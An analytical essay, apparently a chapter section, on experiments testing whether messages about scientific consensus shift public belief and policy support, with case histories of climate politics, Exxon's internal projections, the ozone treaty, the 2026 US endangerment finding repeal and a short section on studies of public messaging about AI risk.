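*The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) repeated the test with a larger sample of 6,301 Americans and gave clearer measurements. Half of them read that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming was happening. The survey also included questions about the Apple Watch, drunk driving and a new *Star Wars* film to hide its purpose. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

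| Question | Average change with the message | Average change without it | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree (0 to 100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Global warming is caused by humans (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Global warming is happening (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Worry about global warming (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

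If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.88 means that the average person who read the message raised their estimate by more than 81 per cent of non-readers did. For support for action, the figure is 54 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect. The groups differed by 0.08 of a point on a seven-point scale, equivalent to one person in twelve or thirteen moving up one point and nobody else changing. The question was also undemanding, since it asked whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change without mentioning a tax, a ban or any other burden.

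Research elsewhere shows the same decline. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tried the message on 10,527 people. Its effect was d = 0.47 on perceived consensus and 0.10 or less on beliefs about climate change, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The average effect, on a scale almost identical to d, was 0.55 for perceived consensus and 0.12 for belief in the scientific facts. Another meta-analysis, *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), covered many kinds of message besides those about consensus. The average effect on attitudes was only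 0.08, and opinions on policy were harder to change than belief in climate change.

Smaller experiments often find no effect on policy views. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, surveyed 1,300 Americans. One group read exact figures from a survey of climate scientists, including that 94 per cent were very certain global warming was under way. Their belief that it was under way rose by about 6 points out of 100, and their belief that humans were accelerating it rose by 5. But they were no more likely than the control group to think that policy decisions were urgent, and they did not pledge significantly more of a possible $50 prize to a group promoting energy efficiency. A third group, told only that an "overwhelming majority" of scientists agreed, did not change its beliefs.

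A message that scientists agree may also have less effect when it is not the main point of a text. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, put such a message near the end of a news story about climate change raising the price of beer. Among their 1,048 participants, those who read this version estimated the consensus at 85 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for those who read the story without the message. The two groups did not differ in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

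These results do not contradict the 2019 replication. To detect an effect as small as 0.09 reliably, an experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group, and neither of these experiments had more than about 450. But they do rule out a large effect on policy views from a single reading of the message. Supporters of the model reply that a real campaign would repeat the message many times through trusted speakers. That is reasonable, but a real campaign would also face opponents, and most of the experiments had none.

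The historical cases did not depend much on persuading the public that experts agreed. The parents who wrote to senators about strontium-90 in 1963 were already alarmed, and scientists had given them a precise reason and a specific demand. If a single statement of expert agreement barely increases support for regulation, scientists probably influenced those laws mostly by giving people such reasons and demands, or through their direct access to officials.

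### When experts seem to disagree

Luntz's advice concerned the opposite change, and the experiments partly support him there too. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even a small amount of perceived dissent can reduce public support. If so, an industry does not have to persuade people that most scientists agree with it, and a few credible dissenters may be enough.

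*New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports two experiments on misinformation about the consensus, both using a bogus petition that claimed thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. In the first, 207 Americans read the consensus message and some then saw the petition, which lowered their estimates of the consensus and, to a lesser extent, their belief that climate change was happening. In the second, 755 people either saw the petition or did a neutral task. Those who saw the petition gave lower estimates of the consensus, were less convinced that humans cause climate change, worried less and were less willing to support action.

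Neither sample was representative, and many participants were liberal and so likely to accept climate science already. Van der Linden, one of the researchers, was surprised that misinformation affected them too. The petition's thousands of names can also mislead, because they sound like a large part of the profession to readers who don't know how many people belong to it. A percentage avoids this problem because it accounts for the profession's size.

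### Does perceived consensus cause the other changes?

Before 2015, most of the evidence came from surveys at a single point in time, which found that people who thought scientists agreed were more likely to accept climate change and support policies against it. But people's views on climate change could also have influenced whether they thought scientists agreed. Someone who rejects climate change may say that scientists are divided to justify that view, and someone who worries about it may have read more about the science.

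Experiments solve part of this problem because researchers decide at random who sees the message, so any average difference between the groups afterwards, including the small one in support for action, is an effect of the message. The separate steps are less certain. People whose worry increased also tended to increase their support, but this is only a correlation because nobody was assigned at random to worry more. Some people may be more suggestible and raise all their answers together. Participants also answered the same questions twice within one survey, and some may have repeated the 97 per cent figure without being convinced by it. The Apple Watch and *Star Wars* questions reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

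The two main studies also differ in their findings on how perceived consensus affects support. In the 2015 data, the whole effect passed through beliefs and worry, while in the replication more than half of it did not. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger effects in the larger study. The difference matters more to psychologists who want to know why the effect occurs than to campaigners, who care about its total size.

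It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. When Deryugina and Shurchkov surveyed their participants again six months later, 747 responded. About half the original effect on beliefs seemed to remain, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from no effect. They calculated that they would need between 2,600 and 5,200 participants to be reasonably sure of detecting an effect of that size.

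### Trust in the scientists

In the 2019 replication, American conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62 per cent compared with 76. Critics had expected consensus messages to fail, or even backfire, with people whose politics make the message unwelcome, because of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, the tendency to look harder for faults in evidence that threatens one's existing views. Neither Deryugina and Shurchkov nor Rode and colleagues found that political views made a significant difference to the messages' effect. Results outside the United States are mixed. In the 27-country test the message was more effective among right-leaning people and those with low trust in climate scientists, whereas another large international study found that it worked only among liberals.

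Almost two-thirds of the people who read exact figures in Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment doubted that the figures represented all knowledgeable climate scientists. Most of the doubters objected that the survey covered only American scientists who published in leading journals. Yet the control group, who had not seen the figures, expected such scientists to hold much the same views as other experts. Some participants may therefore have thought of the objection only because they disliked the result, although others may have reasonably concluded that the survey was unusual.

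*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that does not assume people are irrational. If nearly all the scientists in a field agree, they may all have found the truth, or they may all share a bias. A listener who is unsure how good climate scientists are can therefore learn about the scientists, as well as the climate, from their consensus.

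The researchers surveyed 2,545 Americans and gave 847 of them no information except five hypothetical levels of scientific agreement, from 50 to 99 per cent. At each level, these 847 rated how likely human-caused climate change was and how skilled and biased the scientists were. On average, each extra point of agreement raised belief in climate change by 0.24 points. It also made the scientists who accepted climate change seem more skilled, by 0.15 points, and more biased, by 0.11. For 26 per cent of participants, belief in climate change fell overall as agreement rose. Changes in how participants saw the scientists explained more of the differences between participants than age, income or politics did.

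Orchinik and colleagues then gave other participants a short account of the long history of climate science, which raised belief in climate change by a further 2.4 points on average. A paragraph about the rules that limit bias in research did little to make scientists seem less biased. The use of imaginary levels of agreement is a weakness, because people who answer the same question five times may feel they should vary their answers. In two further experiments, opinions of the scientists accounted for 40 per cent and 9 per cent of the effect, so the size of their share is uncertain. The explanation still helps with the tobacco case. The companies could weaken a consensus by finding dissenters, but they could also accuse the researchers of bias, and then even unanimous agreement would not convince everyone.

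### Do scientists lose credibility by campaigning?

The climate scientists who avoided proposing policies in the 1980s feared that people would stop trusting them if they took sides. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding, while in others he urged action or recommended a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he proposed limiting emissions from coal plants.

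Taking sides in party politics appears to damage trust more. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and Zhang (2023) later told a random selection of Americans about it for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. The endorsement did little to change opinions of either candidate.

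These two experiments suggest that scientists can usually recommend a policy in their own field without losing credibility, but that backing a politician is riskier. Neither reproduced a real campaign, where opponents respond, and the fictional climate scientist faced nothing like the attacks on Linus Pauling.

### Messages about artificial intelligence

Researchers have tested fewer messages about artificial intelligence (AI), and have mostly asked which danger people respond to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about human extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of the six.

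The researchers want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and they argue that people avoid thinking about death and respond better to dangers they can picture in their own lives. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so it does not show that the best message would make anybody sign a petition or that the worst would have no effect. Emphasising one danger also does not necessarily distract people from another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

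Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer and more personal form of persuasion, a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of AI more capable than humans. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then put common objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

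The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges that were mostly 15 or 20 points wide. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. About a third of the audience gave a higher answer afterwards, 61 per cent gave the same one, and 7 per cent a lower one. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

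The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no control group. People who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of those surveyed already thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. The talk probably persuaded some newcomers, but the study tested one speaker's arguments and cannot separate their effect from that of his authority or the evening as a whole.

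None of these three studies varied how much participants thought AI experts agreed with one another, so none tested the gateway belief model on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest. They found that messages appealing to consensus were less effective than messages about concrete risks, but they did not compare different levels of agreement or measure what people believed afterwards.

A campaigner who wanted to copy the climate message would also need an honest figure for expert agreement. In a 2023 survey of AI specialists, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but the signatures do not show what share of the field agrees. An experiment could instead show people the full range of specialists' estimates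 and test whether a small chance of a very great harm increases support for regulation even when the experts are divided.

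## Why agreement on climate change did not defeat the fossil-fuel industry

Climate scientists have measured their own agreement more often than researchers in almost any other field, partly in the hope of persuading the public. John Cook, who led the best-known count, gave that reason in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*. Every count found that climate scientists agree almost unanimously on the cause of warming. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024, and in February 2026 the American government revoked the finding that was the basis for its limits on greenhouse gases.

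### Counting the papers

The historian Naomi Oreskes made the first well-known count of scientific agreement on climate change in 2004. She read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. In three-quarters of them, the authors accepted, openly or by implication, that humans were causing most of the recent warming. The rest were about methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none of the 928 rejected the idea.

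Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. They found that 32.6 per cent endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it and 0.3 per cent were uncertain. The famous figure of 97 per cent excludes the other 66.4 per cent, which took no position. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 that were not about climate science, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718.

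The measured agreement depends on how one treats the silent papers.

| Count | Abstracts | Endorsements as a share of all abstracts | Endorsements as a share of those taking a position | Share that do not reject human causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 | 32.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 31% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

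Lynas and colleagues prefer the last column. They follow the geologist James Powell, who pointed out that researchers writing about plate tectonics rarely say that they accept it. They also think it unlikely that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would publish many studies of its effects without raising the question. But an ecologist who studies how fish respond to warmer water has probably never examined why the water is warming, so her silence is weak evidence about the cause. The fourth column is therefore fairer, although it rests on far fewer papers.

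Raters also had to decide what counted as an endorsement. In the 2021 sample, only 19 abstracts stated that humans were the main cause of warming. Another 413 treated human-caused warming as a fact without saying how much of the total it explained, and 460 implied it. Cook's critics have emphasized how few abstracts fell into the strictest group. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), the economist Richard Tol also complained that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how it kept the ratings independent.

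These are fair criticisms of the method, but they give little reason to expect a different result. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, 97.2 per cent of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus. A 2009 survey of actively publishing climate scientists also found 97 per cent agreement. Tol himself wrote that he had very little reason to doubt that the consensus was correct.

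Lynas and colleagues also wrote software to find sceptical papers by learning which words, such as "cosmic" and "rays", were common in them. They read the 1,000 abstracts that the software scored highest, which brought their count of sceptical papers to 31. The software probably missed most of them, because four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 would imply about 120 in the whole collection. Even 120 would be little more than one in a thousand.

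All three counts concern the cause of warming. An author can accept that humans are causing it and still disagree with colleagues about how much harm it will do or whether to tax petrol.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

Some of the industry's own researchers shared the consensus. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon scientists had been warning executives about potentially catastrophic warming since at least 1977. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the temperature projections in such documents with what happened later. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003, in seven memos and five papers. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the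 other four from outside research.

Supran and colleagues compared the projections with measured temperatures in two ways. The simpler way is to compare the rate of warming per decade. This can make a good model look bad, because its makers also had to guess how much carbon dioxide people would emit. The second way therefore compares the warming with the extra heat that the gas traps. If the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from C<sub>0</sub> to C, the extra heat in watts per square metre is

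F = 5.35 × ln(C / C<sub>0</sub>)

A doubling gives 3.7, so a model that projects warming of T degrees implies this much warming for each doubling:

3.7 × T / F

If the concentration rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, F is about 1.0. A model that projects half a degree of warming over that period implies about 1.85 degrees per doubling, which researchers can compare with the figure calculated the same way from measurements.

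On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections matched the observations within the margin of error. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 matched. On the second test, 12 of 16 matched, or 9 of 12 when each graph or table is counted once. The projections averaged 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, the same as independent models within the uncertainty. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is perfect and zero is no better than predicting no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent for warming over time. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

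In public, Exxon's executives emphasized doubt about the causes of warming. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of ExxonMobil, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about the main causes in 2013.

The researchers are not neutral. Oreskes co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, and she and Geoffrey Supran have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly criticised ExxonMobil. But the scoring uses published methods, and anyone with the documents can repeat it. The claim that Exxon "knew" needs more care, because in 1982 nobody could tell which forecasts would prove accurate. The company's scientists also published some of theirs in journals, so Exxon was not hiding a discovery. The case against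 the company rests on its executives' later statements, which cast doubt on conclusions that its own scientists and nearly everyone else in the field had reached.

### The campaign against Kyoto

In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity companies, including Exxon, formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose binding limits on emissions. Its own scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". They also rebutted the main sceptical theories, but the coalition's managers had that section removed. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) describes the coalition as one of several industry groups that funded sceptical scientists to attack the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

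In 1996 Frederick Seitz, who had earlier run a research programme for a tobacco company, accused scientists of improperly altering a chapter of the panel's second report. The charge was unfounded, because the authors had changed it in response to reviewers, as the panel's rules required. But Grundmann thinks the accusation worked, since most people would not follow the technical details and would remember only that somebody had questioned the panel's integrity.

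In Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to binding targets for the first time, promising to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Scientists working with the IPCC had estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to stop the concentration of the gas from rising. Before the meeting, American industry groups spent about $13 million on advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". With this slogan, they attacked the treaty for exempting poorer countries but did not dispute the science. In July 1997 the Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that exempted poorer countries or would seriously harm the economy.

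President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. That June a State Department official met the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, and the official's briefing notes said that Bush had rejected the protocol partly because of the coalition's input. By then the coalition was losing members. BP's chief executive, John Browne, had said in May 1997 that companies should consider policy once the link between greenhouse gases and climate change "cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. BP and later Shell left, and the coalition closed in 2002, saying that it had served its purpose.

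### Did manufactured doubt delay action?

If manufactured doubt was the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have acted once they accepted the science, and the United States, where the industry spent most, to have lagged furthest behind. The United States did lag. In a 2016 poll that Lynas and colleagues cite, only 27 per cent of American adults thought that almost all scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change.

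Accepting the science did not lead governments to agree on how to cut emissions. When they met in The Hague in November 2000, most agreed that the Earth was warming and that this would do harm, but the talks collapsed because the European Union and a group led by the United States could not agree on how far countries could meet their targets by buying emission cuts abroad or planting forests. Clinton's administration called the science "clear and compelling" and campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, but the Senate had objected to the treaty's costs and exemptions. Norway has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991 and has had little organised denial, yet it remains a large exporter of oil and gas. Experiments that told people about the scientific consensus also suggest that correcting their beliefs about it would have raised support for regulation only slightly.

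The documents show that the industry set out to create doubt and that it had access to the officials who rejected Kyoto. Its campaign probably helped delay American action, but it cannot explain why governments that never believed the campaign also did so little.

### The cost of replacing fossil fuels

DuPont could stop making CFCs at little cost, and most people could give them up without noticing, but fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990 and still do. Sunstein, who put the American benefits of the ozone treaty far above its costs, cites estimates that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad and in the future. On this account, rich countries with high emissions should resist most, as the United States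 did when its emissions per person were almost five times the world average, around 2000.

Grundmann was unconvinced. He pointed out that CFC producers had also said for almost twenty years that there were no affordable alternatives, and that the alternatives arrived after governments forced producers to act. Six months before the Montreal Protocol, the chairman of the talks thought a cut of no more than 10 to 20 per cent was feasible. Grundmann argued that Europe's progress with renewable energy showed the same could happen with fossil fuels. His argument was premature in 2002. He acknowledged that only Britain and Germany had cut carbon dioxide emissions significantly, largely because much British coal mining had ended and East German industry had collapsed.

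Later events support both sides. Germany and other countries subsidised solar power when it was expensive, which helped create a mass market, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. So regulation does affect costs, as Grundmann said. But most countries built solar and wind power on a large scale only once it was cheap. Texas, whose leaders have fought federal climate rules in court, generates more wind power than any other American state.

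Costs do not explain the timing of American decisions very well. The federal government repealed its climate rules in 2026, when clean alternatives were much cheaper than when it adopted the rules.

### Agreement about causes, disagreement about remedies

Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr., who study science policy, think campaigners expected too much of consensus. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), Sarewitz argued that nature is complex enough to supply respectable evidence for many positions, so people who disagree about values can each find facts that support them, and more research gives them more to argue about. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke compared responding to an approaching tornado with deciding whether abortion should be legal. Everyone in a room threatened by a tornado wants to survive, so information about its path settles what to do. Information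 about fetal development does not settle the abortion question, because people want different things. He put climate change nearer to the abortion case.

Grundmann found that the two sides' positions at the Hague climate talks did not depend on different scientific models. Environmentalists were divided too. Some American groups supported carbon trading and forest credits, while others saw them as loopholes. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while it was still burning coal, although few German politicians denied the science. Others who accepted the same science thought this was a serious mistake.

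Sarewitz and Pielke's argument has more trouble explaining ozone. Litfin showed that the science of 1987 was compatible with several policies, yet governments still agreed on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. They can agree despite having several options if those options are cheap. Sarewitz and Pielke also cannot easily explain why so many Americans disputed the cause of warming as well as the cure. Sarewitz would answer that they were expressing a dispute about values in scientific terms. That is plausible, but it is as much a description of the industry's strategy as an argument against its importance, because companies were paying to have the dispute put in scientific terms.

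### Party politics

American climate policy now changes with the party in power. The United States joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 under Barack Obama, left it under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in January 2026. One would expect this if party loyalty shapes what people believe about the climate, and further scientific reports should then change little. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2021 Gallup poll that found the gap between the parties still widening. They also cite a count of 139 members of Congress, about a quarter of the total, who refused to accept that humans were changing the climate.

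The parties were much closer when the United States turned against Kyoto. Every Democrat who voted on the 1997 Senate resolution voted for it. As late as 2008, both presidential candidates proposed a limit on emissions with tradable permits. Partisanship can explain why later rules did not last, but not the first failure or the rising emissions in countries where the main parties agree. Partisanship may also be partly a result of the industry's campaign, since conservative think tanks with industry funding helped make doubt about climate science a party position.

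### A panel that informs governments

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to review research, and its authors are supposed to describe policy options without recommending any. Governments nominate the authors and approve the wording of the summaries line by line. Grundmann thinks this design was a mistake. In the ozone dispute, a few scientists such as Sherwood Rowland demanded bans long before their colleagues agreed. Hansen played a similar part in 1988, when he linked a heatwave to global warming before a Senate committee. Grundmann argues that once the panel existed, climate scientists mostly kept within its official consensus and left the sceptics to argue in the newspapers. When a draft leaked in 1999, the co-chairs of one working group advised authors to answer reporters with "no comment", because opponents might use any other answer as evidence of bias.

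Grundmann supported this with a count of newspaper articles about the greenhouse effect published around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed 158, the *Financial Times* 118 and the *New York Times* 83. He concluded that the American public paid too little attention to push its government into a treaty.

For the Kyoto conference, however, his figures are 50 articles in the German paper, 55 in the British one and 53 in the American one. American coverage matched European coverage when it mattered most, but the Senate's view did not change. Two of the other conferences took place in Germany, which probably raised German coverage. Hansen became an outspoken campaigner in the 2000s, and police arrested him at several protests, but no treaty resulted.

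The ozone treaty also had official assessments, and Parson gives them much of the credit for it. The important difference may be the ozone technology panel, whose engineers told governments how quickly each industry could stop using CFCs. The IPCC has reviewed technologies since its first report, but it does not tell governments what each industry could achieve by a given date. Oil company engineers were unlikely to volunteer a schedule for ending the use of oil.

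### The ozone comparison

| | Ozone, up to 1987 | Climate, up to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | A shared forecast, and a hole that nobody could yet explain | Broad agreement that humans were warming the planet |
| Producers | A few large chemical companies, with DuPont in the lead | Thousands of companies and no leader |
| Importance to producers | A small part of their sales | Usually their main business |
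| Substitutes | Expected within about five years of regulation | Available for some uses, mostly at a higher price |
| American position | Sought a cut of about 95 per cent | Senate opposed the treaty's basic terms |
| Cost of staying out | Restrictions on trade with members | None |

The science was less settled in the ozone dispute, which governments resolved, than in the climate dispute. The two cases also differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. In *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics* (2014), the political scientist Thomas Hickmann argues that national interests influenced how scientists produced and interpreted key findings in both regimes. This is a problem for Haas, who treats expert knowledge mainly as an influence on governments. But if interests shaped the science in both cases, that influence alone cannot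 explain why the outcomes were so different.

Grundmann attributes the different outcomes to a visible network of campaigning scientists and officials, which won public trust in the ozone dispute but not in the climate dispute. He is right that no fossil-fuel producer could lead the rest as DuPont did with CFCs. When BP broke with other oil companies, he thought more might follow, but few did for long, and BP later returned to expanding oil and gas production.

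Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced many CFCs, provide a better test. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, and in 2022 the US Senate approved the change by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. The scientific case rested on the same climate research that many of those Republicans had resisted elsewhere, but the chemical companies had substitutes to sell and wanted the rule. By contrast, farmers resisted controls on methyl bromide, and progress was slow despite the same treaty and expert panels. Campaigning and party loyalty may also have played a role, but together the two cases suggest that the cost to powerful industries mattered most.

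### The endangerment finding

American law once gave the scientific consensus direct legal force. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that these gases were pollutants under the act. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that the Court left the agency with only a "scientific judgment" to make about whether the gases contribute to climate change. The agency could not refuse to regulate them merely because it preferred another policy.

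In December 2007, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases were dangerous, and officials declined to open the email. The Obama administration issued the finding in December 2009, and vehicle standards followed in 2010. The law made the finding depend on evidence that only scientists could supply, so their influence on it was decisive. But without an administration willing to act, the finding would have come later or not at all.

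In 2025 the second Trump administration set out to revoke the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Energy Department recruited five scientists known for dissenting from mainstream views, who delivered *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025) in July. According to the Department of Energy's *Climate* page, they concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They also wrote that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that the direct effects of American policies on the global climate would be too small to detect. They did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they disputed how much harm the warming does and whether cutting emissions is worthwhile, which counts of papers agreeing on human-caused warming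 do not settle.

The EPA cited the report when it proposed the repeal. More than 85 climate scientists then published a rebuttal of over 400 pages. Climate economists, including some whose research the five had cited, objected separately in the Salata Institute's *Public Comment on the DOE* (2025). In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it.

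In January 2026 a federal court declared that the Energy Department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership for advisory committees, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The five researchers who wrote the department's report may well have believed what they wrote. But the government had chosen them for their dissent, and a reader who saw only their report would not have known how few scientists shared their views. The propagandist in the selective-sharing model misleads policymakers in much the same way.

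When the EPA signed the repeal on 12 February 2026, it dropped the argument that the science was too uncertain. According to Kranz and colleagues, it argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to count, and that regulating them would be costly and futile. It also argued that Congress must give an agency clearer authority before the agency takes on so large a question. Kranz and colleagues reply that the Supreme Court rejected several of these arguments in 2007, and that calling the emissions insignificant is itself a scientific conclusion.

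The EPA repealed the rule even though the scientific consensus survived. The scientists' response may have persuaded the agency that it would lose a fight over evidence. The law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026) describes the choice to argue about legal authority instead as a deliberate strategy. Another good explanation is that later administrations could reverse a scientific judgment, but would have to obey a court ruling that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases.

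The repeal of the endangerment finding took effect in April 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Twenty-four states have sued over it, along with health and environmental groups, young people and an electric-vehicle association. By mid-August the court of appeals in Washington had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal. On 5 October the court refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The Supreme Court may have the last word. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* still serves, while three of the four dissenters do, according to Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major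 Questions* (2026).

In September the agency repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power stations, citing cost and technical feasibility. It also proposed to remove the rest by applying its reasoning about vehicles to them, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026).

The repeal may yet hurt the oil companies in court. Cities and states are suing them for climate damage, relying partly on the documents that Supran and colleagues studied. The companies argue that federal law overrides such claims, but Clark (2026) reports in *EPA climate rollback could thwart Big Oil’s next Supreme Court fight* that this defence may be weaker now that the federal government has given up regulating greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 5 October in one of these cases, brought by Boulder, Colorado.

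### Where agreement had legal force

Courts elsewhere have turned the panel's findings into obligations. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, more than the government had planned. The number came from a 2007 IPCC report, which found that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to two degrees. Since the Dutch government accepted the science, the judges could treat the range as common ground. Scientists' influence on the order was decisive, because the judges would have had no basis for a number without their range.

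In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, a figure taken from global scenarios. An appeals court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage reduction a single company should meet. Scientists can calculate how much the world must cut, but dividing the total among companies requires a judgment about fairness.

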